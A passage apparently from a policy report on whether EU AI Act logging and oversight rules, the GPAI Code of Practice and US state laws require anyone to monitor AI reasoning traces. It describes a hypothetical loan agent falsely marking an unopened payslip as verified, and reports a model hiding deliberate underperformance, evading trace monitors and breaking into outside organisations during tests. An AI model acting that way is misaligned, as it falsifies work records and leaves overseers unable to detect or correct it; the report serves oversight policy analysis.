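None of the explanation duties in the GDPR, Article 86 of the AI Act or US credit law requires a lender to show an affected person the reasoning trace, though the right of access to personal data might cover parts of it. These duties would therefore make traces less informative only if a court, regulator or legislature first treated traces as explanations, developers then responded by rewarding traces that read well, and that reward conflicted with what the model was actually doing. The experiments support only the claim that such a reward makes traces less informative.

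Developers could avoid the harm even under a disclosure law if they did not use the trace to compute the reward, and legislators could require this in the same law. The harm could also occur without such a law. If customers could read the raw traces and a developer trained the model on their ratings, the developer would be rewarding the model for leaving out whatever customers don't like to read.

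## Logging, oversight and incident rules for high-risk systems

The AI Act also has rules on how a high-risk system behaves across all its cases, and these look much more like monitoring than the explanation duties do. Companies must record events, assign people to oversee the system, follow its performance after sale and report serious incidents. None of these rules mentions reasoning traces, so whether they cover the loan agent's sentence about the payslip is a matter of interpretation.

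| Article | What it requires | Who must do it | Who gets the result | For how long | Start date for Annex III systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | A system that can record events automatically | Provider | Provider and deployer | The system's lifetime | 2 December 2027 |
| 13 | Instructions on the system's abilities, limits, oversight and logs | Provider | Deployer | No period in the article | 2 December 2027 |
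| 14 | A design that lets people oversee the system and stop it | Provider | The people who oversee it | While the system is in use | 2 December 2027 |
| 19 | Keeping the logs under its control | Provider | Provider, and authorities on request | At least six months | 2 December 2027 |
| 26 | Human oversight, monitoring, keeping logs | Deployer | Provider and authorities, if the deployer finds a risk or incident | At least six months for logs | 2 December 2027 |
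| 72 | Collecting and analysing data on performance | Provider | Provider; the plan goes into the technical documentation | The system's lifetime | Formally 2 August 2026 |
| 73 | Reporting serious incidents | Provider | Market surveillance authority | Normally within 15 days of learning of the incident | Formally 2 August 2026 |

### Who owes the duties, and from when

The lender is the deployer because it uses the agent, but it may also be the provider. Under Article 25, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reprints from the consolidated Act, a company becomes the provider if it changes the purpose of a general-purpose AI system in a way that makes the system high-risk. A lender that set a general office agent to score loan applications would probably become the provider and owe every duty in the table. It would also need a written agreement with the model's supplier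 specifying the information and technical access it needs to comply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed most of the high-risk rules, added fines for breaking this rule on agreements.

Articles 72 and 73 are outside the postponed part of the Act, so they formally apply already. But like Article 86, they depend on the postponed rule that classifies systems as high-risk, so it is unclear whether they bind the lender yet. The revised Article 111(2) adds to the doubt by exempting companies from the Act's high-risk rules for systems in use before the postponed rules start. This exemption covers every Annex III system in use today, unless its design changes significantly after that date.

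The lender could therefore argue that these duties will not apply to its present agent even after December 2027, as long as it does not change the design. Replacing the underlying model might count as a significant change, but the regulation gives no test for this. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

### Is a reasoning trace an "event"?

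Article 12 (European Commission, *Article 12*) requires a high-risk system to allow the automatic recording of "events", a word the Act does not define. These records must serve three purposes: helping people identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, supporting the provider's monitoring after sale, and supporting the deployer's monitoring during use.

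The argument for including traces in logs rests on the purposes of logging under Article 12. A trace can show whether a suspicious entry was a software fault or a false record, even when a log of actions does not, and the two need different repairs. Article 12 also requires a level of traceability that suits the system's intended purpose. An agent that chooses which files to open and which fields to fill in arguably needs a fuller record than a fixed scoring formula.

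A reasoning trace may not count as an "event" under Article 12, because people ordinarily use that word for something that happens at a particular moment, such as an error or a decision, and a trace is text the system generates between such moments. The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems. Their logs must show when someone used the system, which database it searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result. The list doesn't include the steps between the input and the match, even though lawmakers thought these systems sensitive enough to need a list.

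Engineers also tend to read the article narrowly. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for developers, turns it into an "inference log", which records each run of the model and its details. According to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a machine-learning conference paper, current logs typically cover inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors. The paper argues that such logs are not enough to comply in high-risk work. But the failures it says logs should capture are breakdowns in how people and AI systems share, oversee and correct the work, so it does not call for reasoning traces either.

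The narrow reading is probably right in general, because a provider can usually serve all three purposes by recording what the system did. It is weaker where the provider knows of a risk that the system's actions alone would not reveal. If the provider's own tests showed that only the trace distinguished false entries from software faults, the provider would struggle to argue that a log without traces was enough to identify the risk.

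Official guidance had not settled the question by mid-2026. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), published in May, cover only whether a system is high-risk and leave the requirements to later guidelines. The amended Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, which include the logging rule and the deployer's duties.

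A technical standard may provide an answer sooner. In May 2026 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC released a draft on logging, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), for comment. It has a clause on the concept of an event and requirements for choosing which events to log, including a clause on continually reassessing that choice. This structure suggests that providers will have to work out much of the answer from the risks of their own systems. Smith explains in *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) that the European standard builds on an international one, ISO/IEC 24970, and that neither was final in June.

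Once the European standard is final and officially recognised, a provider that follows it will be presumed to comply with Article 12. That would make the standard very influential in practice, but an authority could still try to rebut the presumption, and only a court can give a binding interpretation of "event".

### What the loan agent's logs would show

The lender's logs might or might not reveal the false verification, depending on how much they record.

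| | Log of inputs and results | Log that adds tool calls and errors | Raw trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent recorded the payslip as verified | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The payslip had failed to open | No | Yes | Yes |
| The agent made the entry despite noting the failure | No | Not directly, though the order of events suggests it | Yes |

The case looks normal in the first kind of log. The second kind contains the contradiction, but someone has to compare the two entries to find it. A simple program could do this for every application by searching for payslips that the agent marked as verified after failing to open them. For this misconduct, a good action log and a few lines of code might work as well as a monitor that reads traces. They would not help if the agent quietly marked down applications from certain postcodes, because no two log entries would contradict each other, though a trace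 might not reveal that either.

The duty to keep logs covers only those under the company's control. If the lender runs an open-weight model and its software automatically writes traces into the log, it arguably must keep them for at least six months, along with the rest of the log. If it rents a hosted model, it could store the encrypted copy for six months, but neither the lender nor an inspector could read it without the model company's help. If the lender is the provider of the loan system, Article 19 would not require the model company to keep the readable version.

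The written agreement under Article 25 could fill this gap. But the lender can insist on access to raw traces only if it needs them to comply, which again depends on whether a trace counts as an event. Unless guidelines or a standard establish that it does, a model company can reasonably reply that a log of actions is enough for the lender to comply.

### Does anyone have to read the trace?

A company can keep a trace without anyone looking at it. Article 26 requires the deployer to monitor the system's operation "on the basis of the instructions for use", which the provider writes under Article 13. These instructions must cover the system's capabilities and limits, the measures for human oversight and, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs. The lender would have to have a second model check every trace for false records if the instructions required it, but if they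 required only a weekly review of a sample of refusals, the lender could comply without opening any traces.

Article 14 limits the provider's freedom by requiring a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to spot anomalies and unexpected performance, avoid relying too heavily on the system's output, override its decisions and stop it. Spotting anomalies is the closest these rules come to looking for misbehaviour. But an employee might spot them from error messages, unusual scores and a sample of files, and the article lets the provider choose measures that fit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Still, a provider that knew its agent made false entries could hardly call the oversight effective if nobody could find them.

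These requirements still apply if a lender has an employee approve each refusal. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk. The lender also can't leave oversight to a monitoring model, because Article 26 requires natural persons with the necessary competence, training and authority. A model could read the traces and pass suspicious ones to those people, and a lender with thousands of applications would probably have to do this.

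Under the AI Act, banks and other financial institutions subject to EU internal governance requirements count as meeting the deployer's general monitoring duty if they comply with the governance rules in financial services law. They keep their logs as part of the documentation that law requires. The AI Act adds no separate monitoring routine for these institutions, so whether their staff must read the model's reasoning traces depends on financial law and their supervisor's expectations. They must still assign human overseers and report serious incidents.

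Article 72 more broadly requires the provider to collect, document and analyse relevant data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, including data from deployers. Traces could be relevant data. The Commission originally had the power to impose a template for the monitoring plan, but the amending regulation removed that power and instead requires guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The European Union's stated reason was to let providers fit monitoring to their own organisations. A provider may therefore include traces, or track only error rates and complaints.

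### When a false entry becomes an incident

Suppose an employee does find the false payslip entry. The lender should tell the provider if the information is relevant to monitoring after sale. If the lender has reason to think that the agent may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must also inform the authority and suspend the agent.

A serious incident is a narrower category. The system must have led, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. One false entry that did not change the decision to reject the applicant would be hard to fit into this list. A lawyer could argue that it breaches the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate, and that data protection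 is a fundamental right. That argument would be stronger if the agent had falsified thousands of records and the resulting decisions had harmed people.

Incident reporting therefore starts much later than trace monitoring. If a monitor detected from the trace that the agent was about to make a false entry and blocked it, there would be no harm and nothing to report under Article 73, even though the lender would have learned something important about its system. Once a serious incident has happened, the provider must investigate it and assess the risk. A trace could be valuable evidence in that investigation, but Article 73 doesn't require anyone to record one beforehand.

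Some authorities can order companies to preserve more. In 2026, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises certain AI systems, gained the power to demand access to those systems and explanations of them. It can also make companies retain any data it considers necessary for checking compliance. If a model developer sold a finished loan agent built on its own model, the AI Office could use this power to make the developer keep raw traces. It generally would not supervise a lender that built its agent on another company's model, and it can't recover traces that a company deleted before the order.

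### How data protection limits the storage of traces

A trace from a credit decision contains a lot of personal data. The loan agent's trace repeats the applicant's income and debts, and another trace might include guesses, such as that a gap in someone's pay suggests an illness. The GDPR has especially strict rules for health data. Under the amended Article 2(7), the AI Act does not affect the GDPR, apart from two specific provisions, so a lender can't treat the logging rules as general permission to store everything its agent writes.

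The GDPR allows a company to collect only the personal data it needs for its purpose and to keep them only as long as that purpose requires, with no fixed maximum period. If a trace is a loggable event, the lender can justify keeping it by citing its legal obligation to do so for at least six months, although that minimum does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise. Keeping a trace that is not a loggable event is harder to justify, because the lender needs another legal ground, most likely its legitimate interest in detecting false records, and must weigh that interest against the applicants' interests.

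The purpose also limits what the lender can do with the traces it keeps. Checking whether the agent handled an application properly is close to the purpose the applicant supplied her data for. Training a new model on her trace, or searching old traces for people who might buy insurance, serves a different purpose and would need its own justification.

To monitor traces within these limits, a lender could run a monitor on each one soon after the decision, keep the flagged traces for investigation and delete the rest early. It would store less of the sensitive text, but it could not recheck the deleted traces with a better monitor. OpenAI was able to replay its agents' activity after the attack on Hugging Face only because it still had the records.

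Six months may be too short even for the action log. Suppose the man who overstated his income stops paying in the eighth month of his loan. If the lender kept its logs for only six months, his file would still list his payslip as verified, but the record of the failed attempt to open it would be gone. The Act requires the lender to keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, so there is a good case for keeping the action log until he has repaid the loan. Keeping the full trace that long is harder to justify, because it contains much more about him than the lender needs to show that the payslip never opened.

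## Rules for developers of frontier models

The company that trained the loan agent's model may have its own duties, and the EU rules for such companies do mention reasoning traces. The AI Act sets extra rules for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", its nearest equivalent to frontier models. It presumes a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps.

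Article 55 gives the providers of these models four additional duties: evaluating the model, assessing and mitigating systemic risks, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and maintaining cybersecurity (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). Article 55 doesn't mention reasoning traces, but a code of practice that explains how to meet these duties does. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts developed the code with input from over 1,000 stakeholders.

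The relevant part of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is the Safety and Security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. The drafting chairs wrote it for only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

The chapter covers large-scale harm. Companies that sign must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large cyberattacks; and mass manipulation. A false payslip entry doesn't fall under any of these, but a model that records checks it never made might also do so when its developer uses it to test the safety of another model. The developer therefore has its own reason to look for this behaviour.

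### Commitments and examples

Sentences in the code that begin "Signatories will" commit every company that has signed. The code also gives many examples of how to meet these commitments, but a company may choose other ways. Most references to reasoning traces are in the examples.

| Clause | What it covers | Commitment or example | Who sees the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure 3.5, access | Traces of the most capable released version and of the version with the fewest safeguards | Commitment, "if available" | Independent external evaluators |
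| Measure 3.5, methods | Monitoring hidden traces after release | Example that signatories must take into account | The developer |
| Measure 5.1, point 1 | Removing training data that might lead to unfaithful traces | Example | Nobody in particular |
| Measure 5.1, point 8 | Techniques for transparency into a model's reasoning | Example | Not specified |
| Measure 7.5 | Reporting that a model's traces have become less legible | Example of information that signatories must report when relevant | The AI Office gets a description, not the trace |
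| Appendix 3.4 | Access for the teams that evaluate a model | Commitment, "as appropriate" | The developer's own teams and, through Appendix 3.5, external evaluators |
| Glossary, "internal validity" | Using legible, representative traces to show that a test is sound | Example | Evaluators |

### Who gets to read the traces

Measure 3.5, on monitoring after release, has the firmest wording. Signatories will give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market and to its chains of thought, "if available". The evaluators also get the version with the fewest safeguards and its chains of thought. Signatories must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators, and they normally can't delay the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days.

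"If available" could mean that the model produces a trace, or that the company shows its traces to outsiders. Under the second reading, a company could avoid the commitment by keeping every trace secret. The first reading is more plausible, because the commitment would achieve little if it applied only to traces that outsiders could already see.

The code doesn't distinguish between raw traces and summaries either. A company might offer evaluators the summaries its customers get. But a different model may have written those summaries, so it is hard to call them the tested model's chain of thought. Summaries can also be missing, as UK AISI found in its tests of Astra.

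A company does not have to give evaluators this access if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must raise no materially different risk scenario and score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences. There must also be no known difference between the models, including in their safeguards, that could foreseeably and materially increase the risk. A new model might match an old one on every benchmark but write down much less of its reasoning. If the developer relied on reading the old model's reasoning to keep it safe, the new model should fail the last condition, and outside evaluators should get access to it.

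Appendix 3.4 covers the full evaluation that a company carries out before release. Evaluation teams must have adequate access to the model, "including, as appropriate," its internal activity, raw outputs and chains of thought. Under the glossary, "including" introduces a minimum, and "appropriate" means suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. Teams should therefore get chains of thought, but only for tests that need them. A team testing whether a model is hiding a plan has a stronger case for access than one counting correct answers to chemistry questions.

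Appendix 3.5 gives independent external evaluators the same access before release. The company can release the model without them if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

These rules are unlikely to help the lender. It is a customer and not a qualified evaluator of systemic risk, so it would still have only a summary of what its agent wrote about the payslip.

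### Monitoring after release

Measure 3.5 also commits signatories to monitor their models for as long as they are on the market. The code lists 11 methods, such as collecting feedback from users, paying people who find faults and searching public forums for patterns of use. The last method is to monitor what outsiders can't see, and the code's example is the hidden chains of thought of models that can't be downloaded.

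Signatories must take the list into account, but they don't have to use every method on it. A developer could consider monitoring traces, decide that other methods were enough, and still comply. However, its monitoring as a whole must be appropriate, and under the code's recitals, appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art. As more frontier developers monitor traces, the others will find it harder to justify not doing so. OpenAI already monitors all of Astra's work with software tools.

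If traces become less informative, as OpenAI expects, a developer could argue that the state of the art is now to monitor actions or internal activity instead. The code would then allow the developer to stop reading traces.

### Cleaner data and "transparency into reasoning"

Measure 5.1 commits signatories to appropriate safeguards and gives eight examples, two of which concern traces. One is to filter out training data that might give a model undesirable tendencies, "such as unfaithful chain-of-thought traces". Filtering could help with the known problem of a new model learning from the text of an older model whose traces were already hard to monitor. It would not stop graders from seeing traces, as they accidentally did at OpenAI and Anthropic.

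The example is also about faithfulness, which matters more for an explanation than for a warning. A developer that filtered out every trace containing a false reason would lose some useful warnings, such as the one where the loan agent invented a policy on unreadable documents.

The other example is "achieving transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning", which the code lists among emerging safeguards without defining it. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) repeats the phrase in its list of possible safeguards. The phrase could mean monitoring traces, making them easier to read or showing them to more people. A developer could also try to achieve transparency by rewarding a model for clear and reassuring traces, but this could teach the model to leave its misconduct out of them.

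Another clause partly guards against this mistake, though it doesn't mention traces. Before release, a signatory must send the AI Office a Model Report describing every safeguard and its limitations. The code's example of a limitation, in Measure 7.3, is that training on examples of bad behaviour may make later instances harder to identify. Penalising a model for admitting misconduct has a similar effect, so a developer that did this deliberately as a safeguard should disclose the danger in its report.

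### When a developer relies on traces

Appendix 3.3 of the code comes closest to requiring signatories to measure monitorability, but it doesn't mention traces either. Signatories must test whether their safeguards work, and the more a decision to release a model depends on a safeguard, the more thorough the test must be. They must consider how far the safeguard works as planned, whether anyone has got around it, and how likely it is to become less effective.

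A developer might argue that its model is safe to release because a monitor reads every trace and would catch an attempt at sabotage. To support that claim, the developer would have to test the monitor on known cases of sabotage, including cases in which the model tries to avoid detection. It would also have to consider whether the next round of training might make the traces less informative. OpenAI's tests of how well Astra could evade a monitor are the kind of evidence the developer would need.

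A developer that doesn't rely on trace monitoring has no such duty. It could argue that its model is too weak to cause the harm in question, or that the model can't reach the systems it would need. If the argument is sound, this is reasonable, because there is little point in measuring a safeguard that the argument doesn't depend on. But the developer could then let its model's traces deteriorate without measuring the loss, and might discover the problem only when a later, more capable model needed monitoring.

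### Reporting a less legible trace

Under Measure 7.5, the Model Report must also contain information that helps the AI Office understand material changes in systemic risk. One of the code's examples is information about how well safeguards work, "e.g. if the model's chain-of-thought is less legible by humans". If the AI Office considers that a company is acting in good faith, the company can get up to 15 extra business days for most of the report, but it must still send this information at once in an interim report.

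Legibility is too narrow an example to cover Astra. When a forbidden workaround appears in Astra's trace as ordinary code cleanup, the trace is legible, but a monitor learns less from it. A company that looked only at the example might conclude that it had nothing to report. The commitment itself is broad enough to cover a drop in monitorability, which is relevant to how well a safeguard works even if every word is readable. On that reading, OpenAI, which has signed the code, should report Astra's lower monitorability to the AI Office as well as publishing it in the system card.

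Another example in Measure 7.5 is a new architecture that makes models materially more capable or efficient. This could cover the looped Transformers that Fortune described in Astra, which allow more computation between written tokens. The AI Office could therefore learn of a change that might weaken traces before the traces became hard to read.

The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. If the record of a particular run materially helps people understand a risk, the company must include that too. The code calls these records "trajectories" but doesn't specify whether they include the reasoning between actions. If they do, officials would see some reasoning traces, although the company would decide which runs were important enough to add to the random samples.

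After a serious incident, signatories must analyse the root cause, describing the outputs that led to the incident and what contributed to those outputs. They must keep the information they gather for at least five years. Because evidence can disappear before anyone knows there has been an incident, the code also calls for companies to document relevant information in advance. This goes further than the incident rule for high-risk systems, but the code doesn't list traces among the things to keep.

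### Traces as evidence that a test is sound

The last reference is in the glossary. Signatories must ensure that their evaluations have "internal validity", meaning that the results are as accurate as possible and free from flaws in method. A company can demonstrate this, for example, by using large samples or repeating a test under different conditions. It can also use reasoning traces that are legible to the evaluators and representative of the model's "inner workings".

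A trace can help here because a score alone doesn't show how a model got it. A model might do badly on a test of hacking skills because it lacks them, because its tools failed, or because it was deliberately underperforming, and the trace might show which. But when OpenAI told Astra to underperform covertly, the model's traces rarely revealed this. If such a model's trace showed no sign of underperformance, that would be poor evidence that the test had measured its real ability.

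"Representative" is close in meaning to "faithful", but the code doesn't explain how to establish that a trace is representative. Even a representative and legible trace could be useless for a particular purpose. For example, the loan agent's tidy debt calculation didn't show that the payslip was unopened.

### What the code leaves out

The code sets no minimum level of monitorability. Each company defines its own criteria for acceptable risk, and for the four main risks those criteria must be based at least partly on what its model can do. A company whose model writes no readable reasoning could still comply if it had other evidence that the risk was acceptable. A fixed minimum would be difficult to write because a monitorability score depends on the monitor and the tests as well as the model, but the code also doesn't require companies to publish a score or compare it with their previous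 model's.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives affected people no access to reasoning traces. It provides access for the developer's staff, outside evaluators and, to some extent, the AI Office. Companies publish summaries of their safety frameworks and Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. An applicant seeking an explanation would have to rely on her rights under the GDPR.

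The EU's code also does not ban training that makes traces less informative. It prohibits companies from training on the inputs or outputs of evaluators' test runs under Measure 3.5 without permission, which would prevent a model from learning how outsiders test it. But it has no rule against letting graders see traces in ordinary training. The Frontier Model Forum's January 2026 brief is more specific and recommends that developers not train traces to look nice.

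The chairs of the drafting groups expected the chapter to need updating and suggested reviewing it regularly, for instance every two years, which would put the first review in July 2027. They finished the chapter when OpenAI's o3 was one of the most advanced models, well before OpenAI reported that, in a test, Astra could control the wording of most of its traces.

### What a signature changes

The code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. A company that signs can use the code to show compliance instead of devising its own proof, which should reduce paperwork and increase legal certainty. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed. xAI has signed only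 the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta isn't on the list of signatories.

Article 55 still binds a company that hasn't signed the code. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that such a company can demonstrate compliance by other appropriate methods. It hasn't promised to show traces to evaluators, but it must evaluate its model and mitigate systemic risks, and the AI Office could ask how it does this if nobody outside the company can read the traces. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as a minimum standard that may influence expectations worldwide. If so, the code could affect how regulators judge companies that never signed it.

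According to the code's objectives, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Breaking a commitment in the code doesn't automatically breach the Act either, since Article 55 is the binding rule and a company might satisfy it in another way. But a signatory that refused to give evaluators any traces would lose the easy way to show that it complies.

### What the Commission can demand

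Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or 15 million euros. According to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), it can also interview company staff during investigations and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. An employee could use this channel to report that a company was training its models to hide their reasoning.

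The Commission would normally begin by requesting documents and information under Article 91. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of enforcement, because the AI Office can't judge compliance without reliable information about a model. A request could cover a company's monitorability results or the traces from an incident, if they were necessary to assess compliance.

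If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel (European Commission's *Article 92*). The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), a regulation in force since 10 August 2026, sets out what access the Commission can require, including source code, the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the company's own staff have, and for access beyond that.

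The article on access doesn't mention reasoning traces, but it is broad enough to cover them. If OpenAI's staff can read Astra's raw traces, the Commission can ask to read them when it evaluates the model. It can also require OpenAI to turn off logging of the evaluators' activity when needed to keep the evaluation confidential. The Commission could get new traces by running the model, but not old ones that OpenAI has deleted.

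The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about Article 55. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, as saying that about ten companies received the requests on safety. The Commission also sent these companies guidance on how outsiders should evaluate their models.

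Nemko Digital, a compliance firm, says the questions cover protection against model theft, external evaluators' access, what companies do with the evaluators' recommendations, and monitoring after release. None of these topics is specifically about traces. But a signatory can hardly describe its evaluators' access fully without saying whether they can read traces, because Measure 3.5 requires that access. The requests are a preliminary step, and the Commission had not announced a formal investigation when it confirmed them on 1 September.

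Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, links the requests to the summer's incidents, in which models from both companies broke into outside organisations during tests. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these incidents. The code covers development before and after release, but it can't extend the Act. If the Act doesn't cover such tests, the Commission might have no power to demand the traces that best explain what went wrong.

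### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The law doesn't mention reasoning traces or monitorability, so a company could describe how it monitors traces or describe other safeguards instead.

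If a developer's framework promises to monitor reasoning traces, the promise is legally enforceable. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, which includes a developer's failure to follow its own framework. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore break the law by claiming that it reliably caught sabotage by reading traces when its own tests had shown otherwise, even though no rule required it to read them. These penalties may lead cautious companies to promise less.

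Traces could also matter for incident reports. Developers must normally report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. One type of incident is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during tests designed to provoke it doesn't count. A log might show that an agent had switched off a monitor, but the trace might be the only evidence that it had meant to deceive anyone. The law doesn't require the developer to keep or read that trace, so a developer that examined traces less closely could have fewer incidents to report.

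SB 53 doesn't require an independent audit. The framework must describe how the company uses outside assessors, but unlike Measure 3.5 of the EU's code, the law doesn't entitle those assessors to see reasoning traces.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's approach, so the same arguments about frameworks and incidents should apply. But it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, much less than California does, which would leave them little time to work out from thousands of traces whether a model had been deceiving them.

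## How one explainability requirement hides missing duties

None of the rules described so far clearly requires the lender to read the trace in which its agent admits to the false payslip entry. The lender may not notice this gap, because its compliance checklist probably has a row that seems to cover the subject. Suppose that before launch, a compliance officer fills in a checklist that includes these rows:

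| Row | What the officer asks | Evidence on file | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How well do the scores predict defaults? | Test on past loans | Met |
| Explainability | Can we tell applicants why the agent refused them? | Letter template with the main reason and a counterfactual | Met |
| Security | Can outsiders break into the system? | Simulated attack | Met |

Everything in the explainability row is true. The letter gives the correct reason and a correct counterfactual, so it would probably satisfy the Court of Justice's test in *Dun & Bradstreet*. It also meets the ISO definition of explainability. But the officer can complete the row without asking who reads the agent's traces, and the agent continues to record payslips as verified without opening them.

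The status also stays the same when monitoring gets worse. Suppose the lender replaces the agent's model with one that writes down much less of its reasoning, as GPT-6 Astra does compared with GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor that used to catch most false entries might now miss many. The refusal letters depend on how the agent scores debt and income, so they would be as good as before, and the officer would have no reason to reopen the row.

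A lender that based its checklist on the AI Act would also have rows for logging and human oversight. It could fill these with an action log and a weekly review of some refusals, still without anyone having to open a trace. More rows help only if at least one requires information that isn't in the refusal letter, such as the share of false verifications the lender catches.

### One word for two jobs

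The checklist is invented, but some influential documents use "explainability" just as broadly. The AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US standards agency NIST, lists "explainable and interpretable" as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the framework, says these qualities help the people who operate or oversee a system as well as those who use it. It recommends managing a lack of explainability by describing how the system works in terms that suit each reader's role and knowledge, and adds that explainable systems are easier to debug and monitor.

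This is reasonable advice, but a lender could follow it by describing its scoring method to applicants, managers and auditors, without checking what the agent did in any particular case. NIST mentions real-time monitoring under safety, where a reader looking for explainability might not find it. The framework also predates reasoning models, and NIST is now revising it.

*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how financial authorities deal with AI models that are hard to explain, found no commonly agreed definition of explainability. The Bank for International Settlements published the paper, but the views are the authors' own. US regulators use the term for how a system uses inputs to produce outputs. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, uses it for helping affected people understand how a result came about. The UK's Prudential Regulation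 Authority uses it for how far people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms.

For Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, explainability is about why a model produced an output, and interpretability is about how it did so. They point out that NIST uses the terms the other way round. Two compliance officers could therefore submit different evidence for the same explainability requirement and both cite a respectable source.

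Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also observe that senior managers, consumers and regulators may need different explanations, but that most existing requirements don't distinguish between these audiences. They discuss language models' reasoning traces only as possible explanations. They warn, correctly, that a convincing trace may not reflect how the model reached its conclusion, but they don't consider whether a bank could use the same trace to detect misconduct.

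They suggest that authorities could allow some models that fall slightly short of explainability standards if those models perform much better than simpler ones. Banks would need other safeguards, such as stability tests, human oversight, output monitoring, and circuit breakers that automatically stop a model in extreme situations. A lender that monitored only its agent's outputs would see "payslip verified" and have no reason to look further.

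Even a text about trace monitoring can confuse monitoring with explanation. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends standard tests of a trace's clarity, coherence and faithfulness, which would give the model a "transparency" score. These are qualities of a good explanation. The loan agent's tidy debt calculation could score well on all three without showing a monitor that the payslip never opened.

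Commercial writing sometimes treats the trace as the explanation. *The Encrypted Reasoning Problem*, the newsletter issue that argued for showing customers raw traces, ranks AI systems on a single "explainability hierarchy". A refusal letter that mentions only "credit risk factors" is at level 1, a summary of the reasoning is at level 2, and a complete readable trace, described as appropriate for high-risk systems, is at level 3. This ranking treats a trace as a more detailed letter and leaves out counterfactuals, which may be what the refused applicant needs most.

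In *Interpretable Reasoning as a Regulatory Requirement*, Hain (2025) wants companies to log every reasoning trace in a "ledger of accountability". Hain is the marketing coordinator of Sapien, which sells services for AI training data. The article proposes four controls: recording the full trace, testing whether it is complete and true to the model's reasoning, measuring how much it varies between runs, and checking that auditors can understand it. A company could apply all four without checking any trace for misconduct. Hain also wrongly describes California's SB 53 as requiring transparency audits for automated decision systems. The law covers developers of frontier models and doesn't require an independent audit.

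Five texts are too few to show how common this confusion is. Hain and the newsletter have no official authority, and NIST explicitly writes for overseers as well as users. None of the five describes a company that neglected monitoring because it had good explanations. The risk is that a compliance officer who treats explanation and monitoring as one requirement can find apparent support in these texts.

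### Can one transparency duty serve both purposes?

There is a good argument for a broad duty. Explanations and warnings can come from the same records. The lender has to keep an applicant's data, her score and the model version to tell her why the agent refused her, and an overseer needs these records too. NIST points out that it is hard to tell whether an opaque system is accurate, secure or fair, so general transparency supports many other checks. A broad rule can also cover systems that legislators did not foresee, and a small lender may find one duty easier to manage than six.

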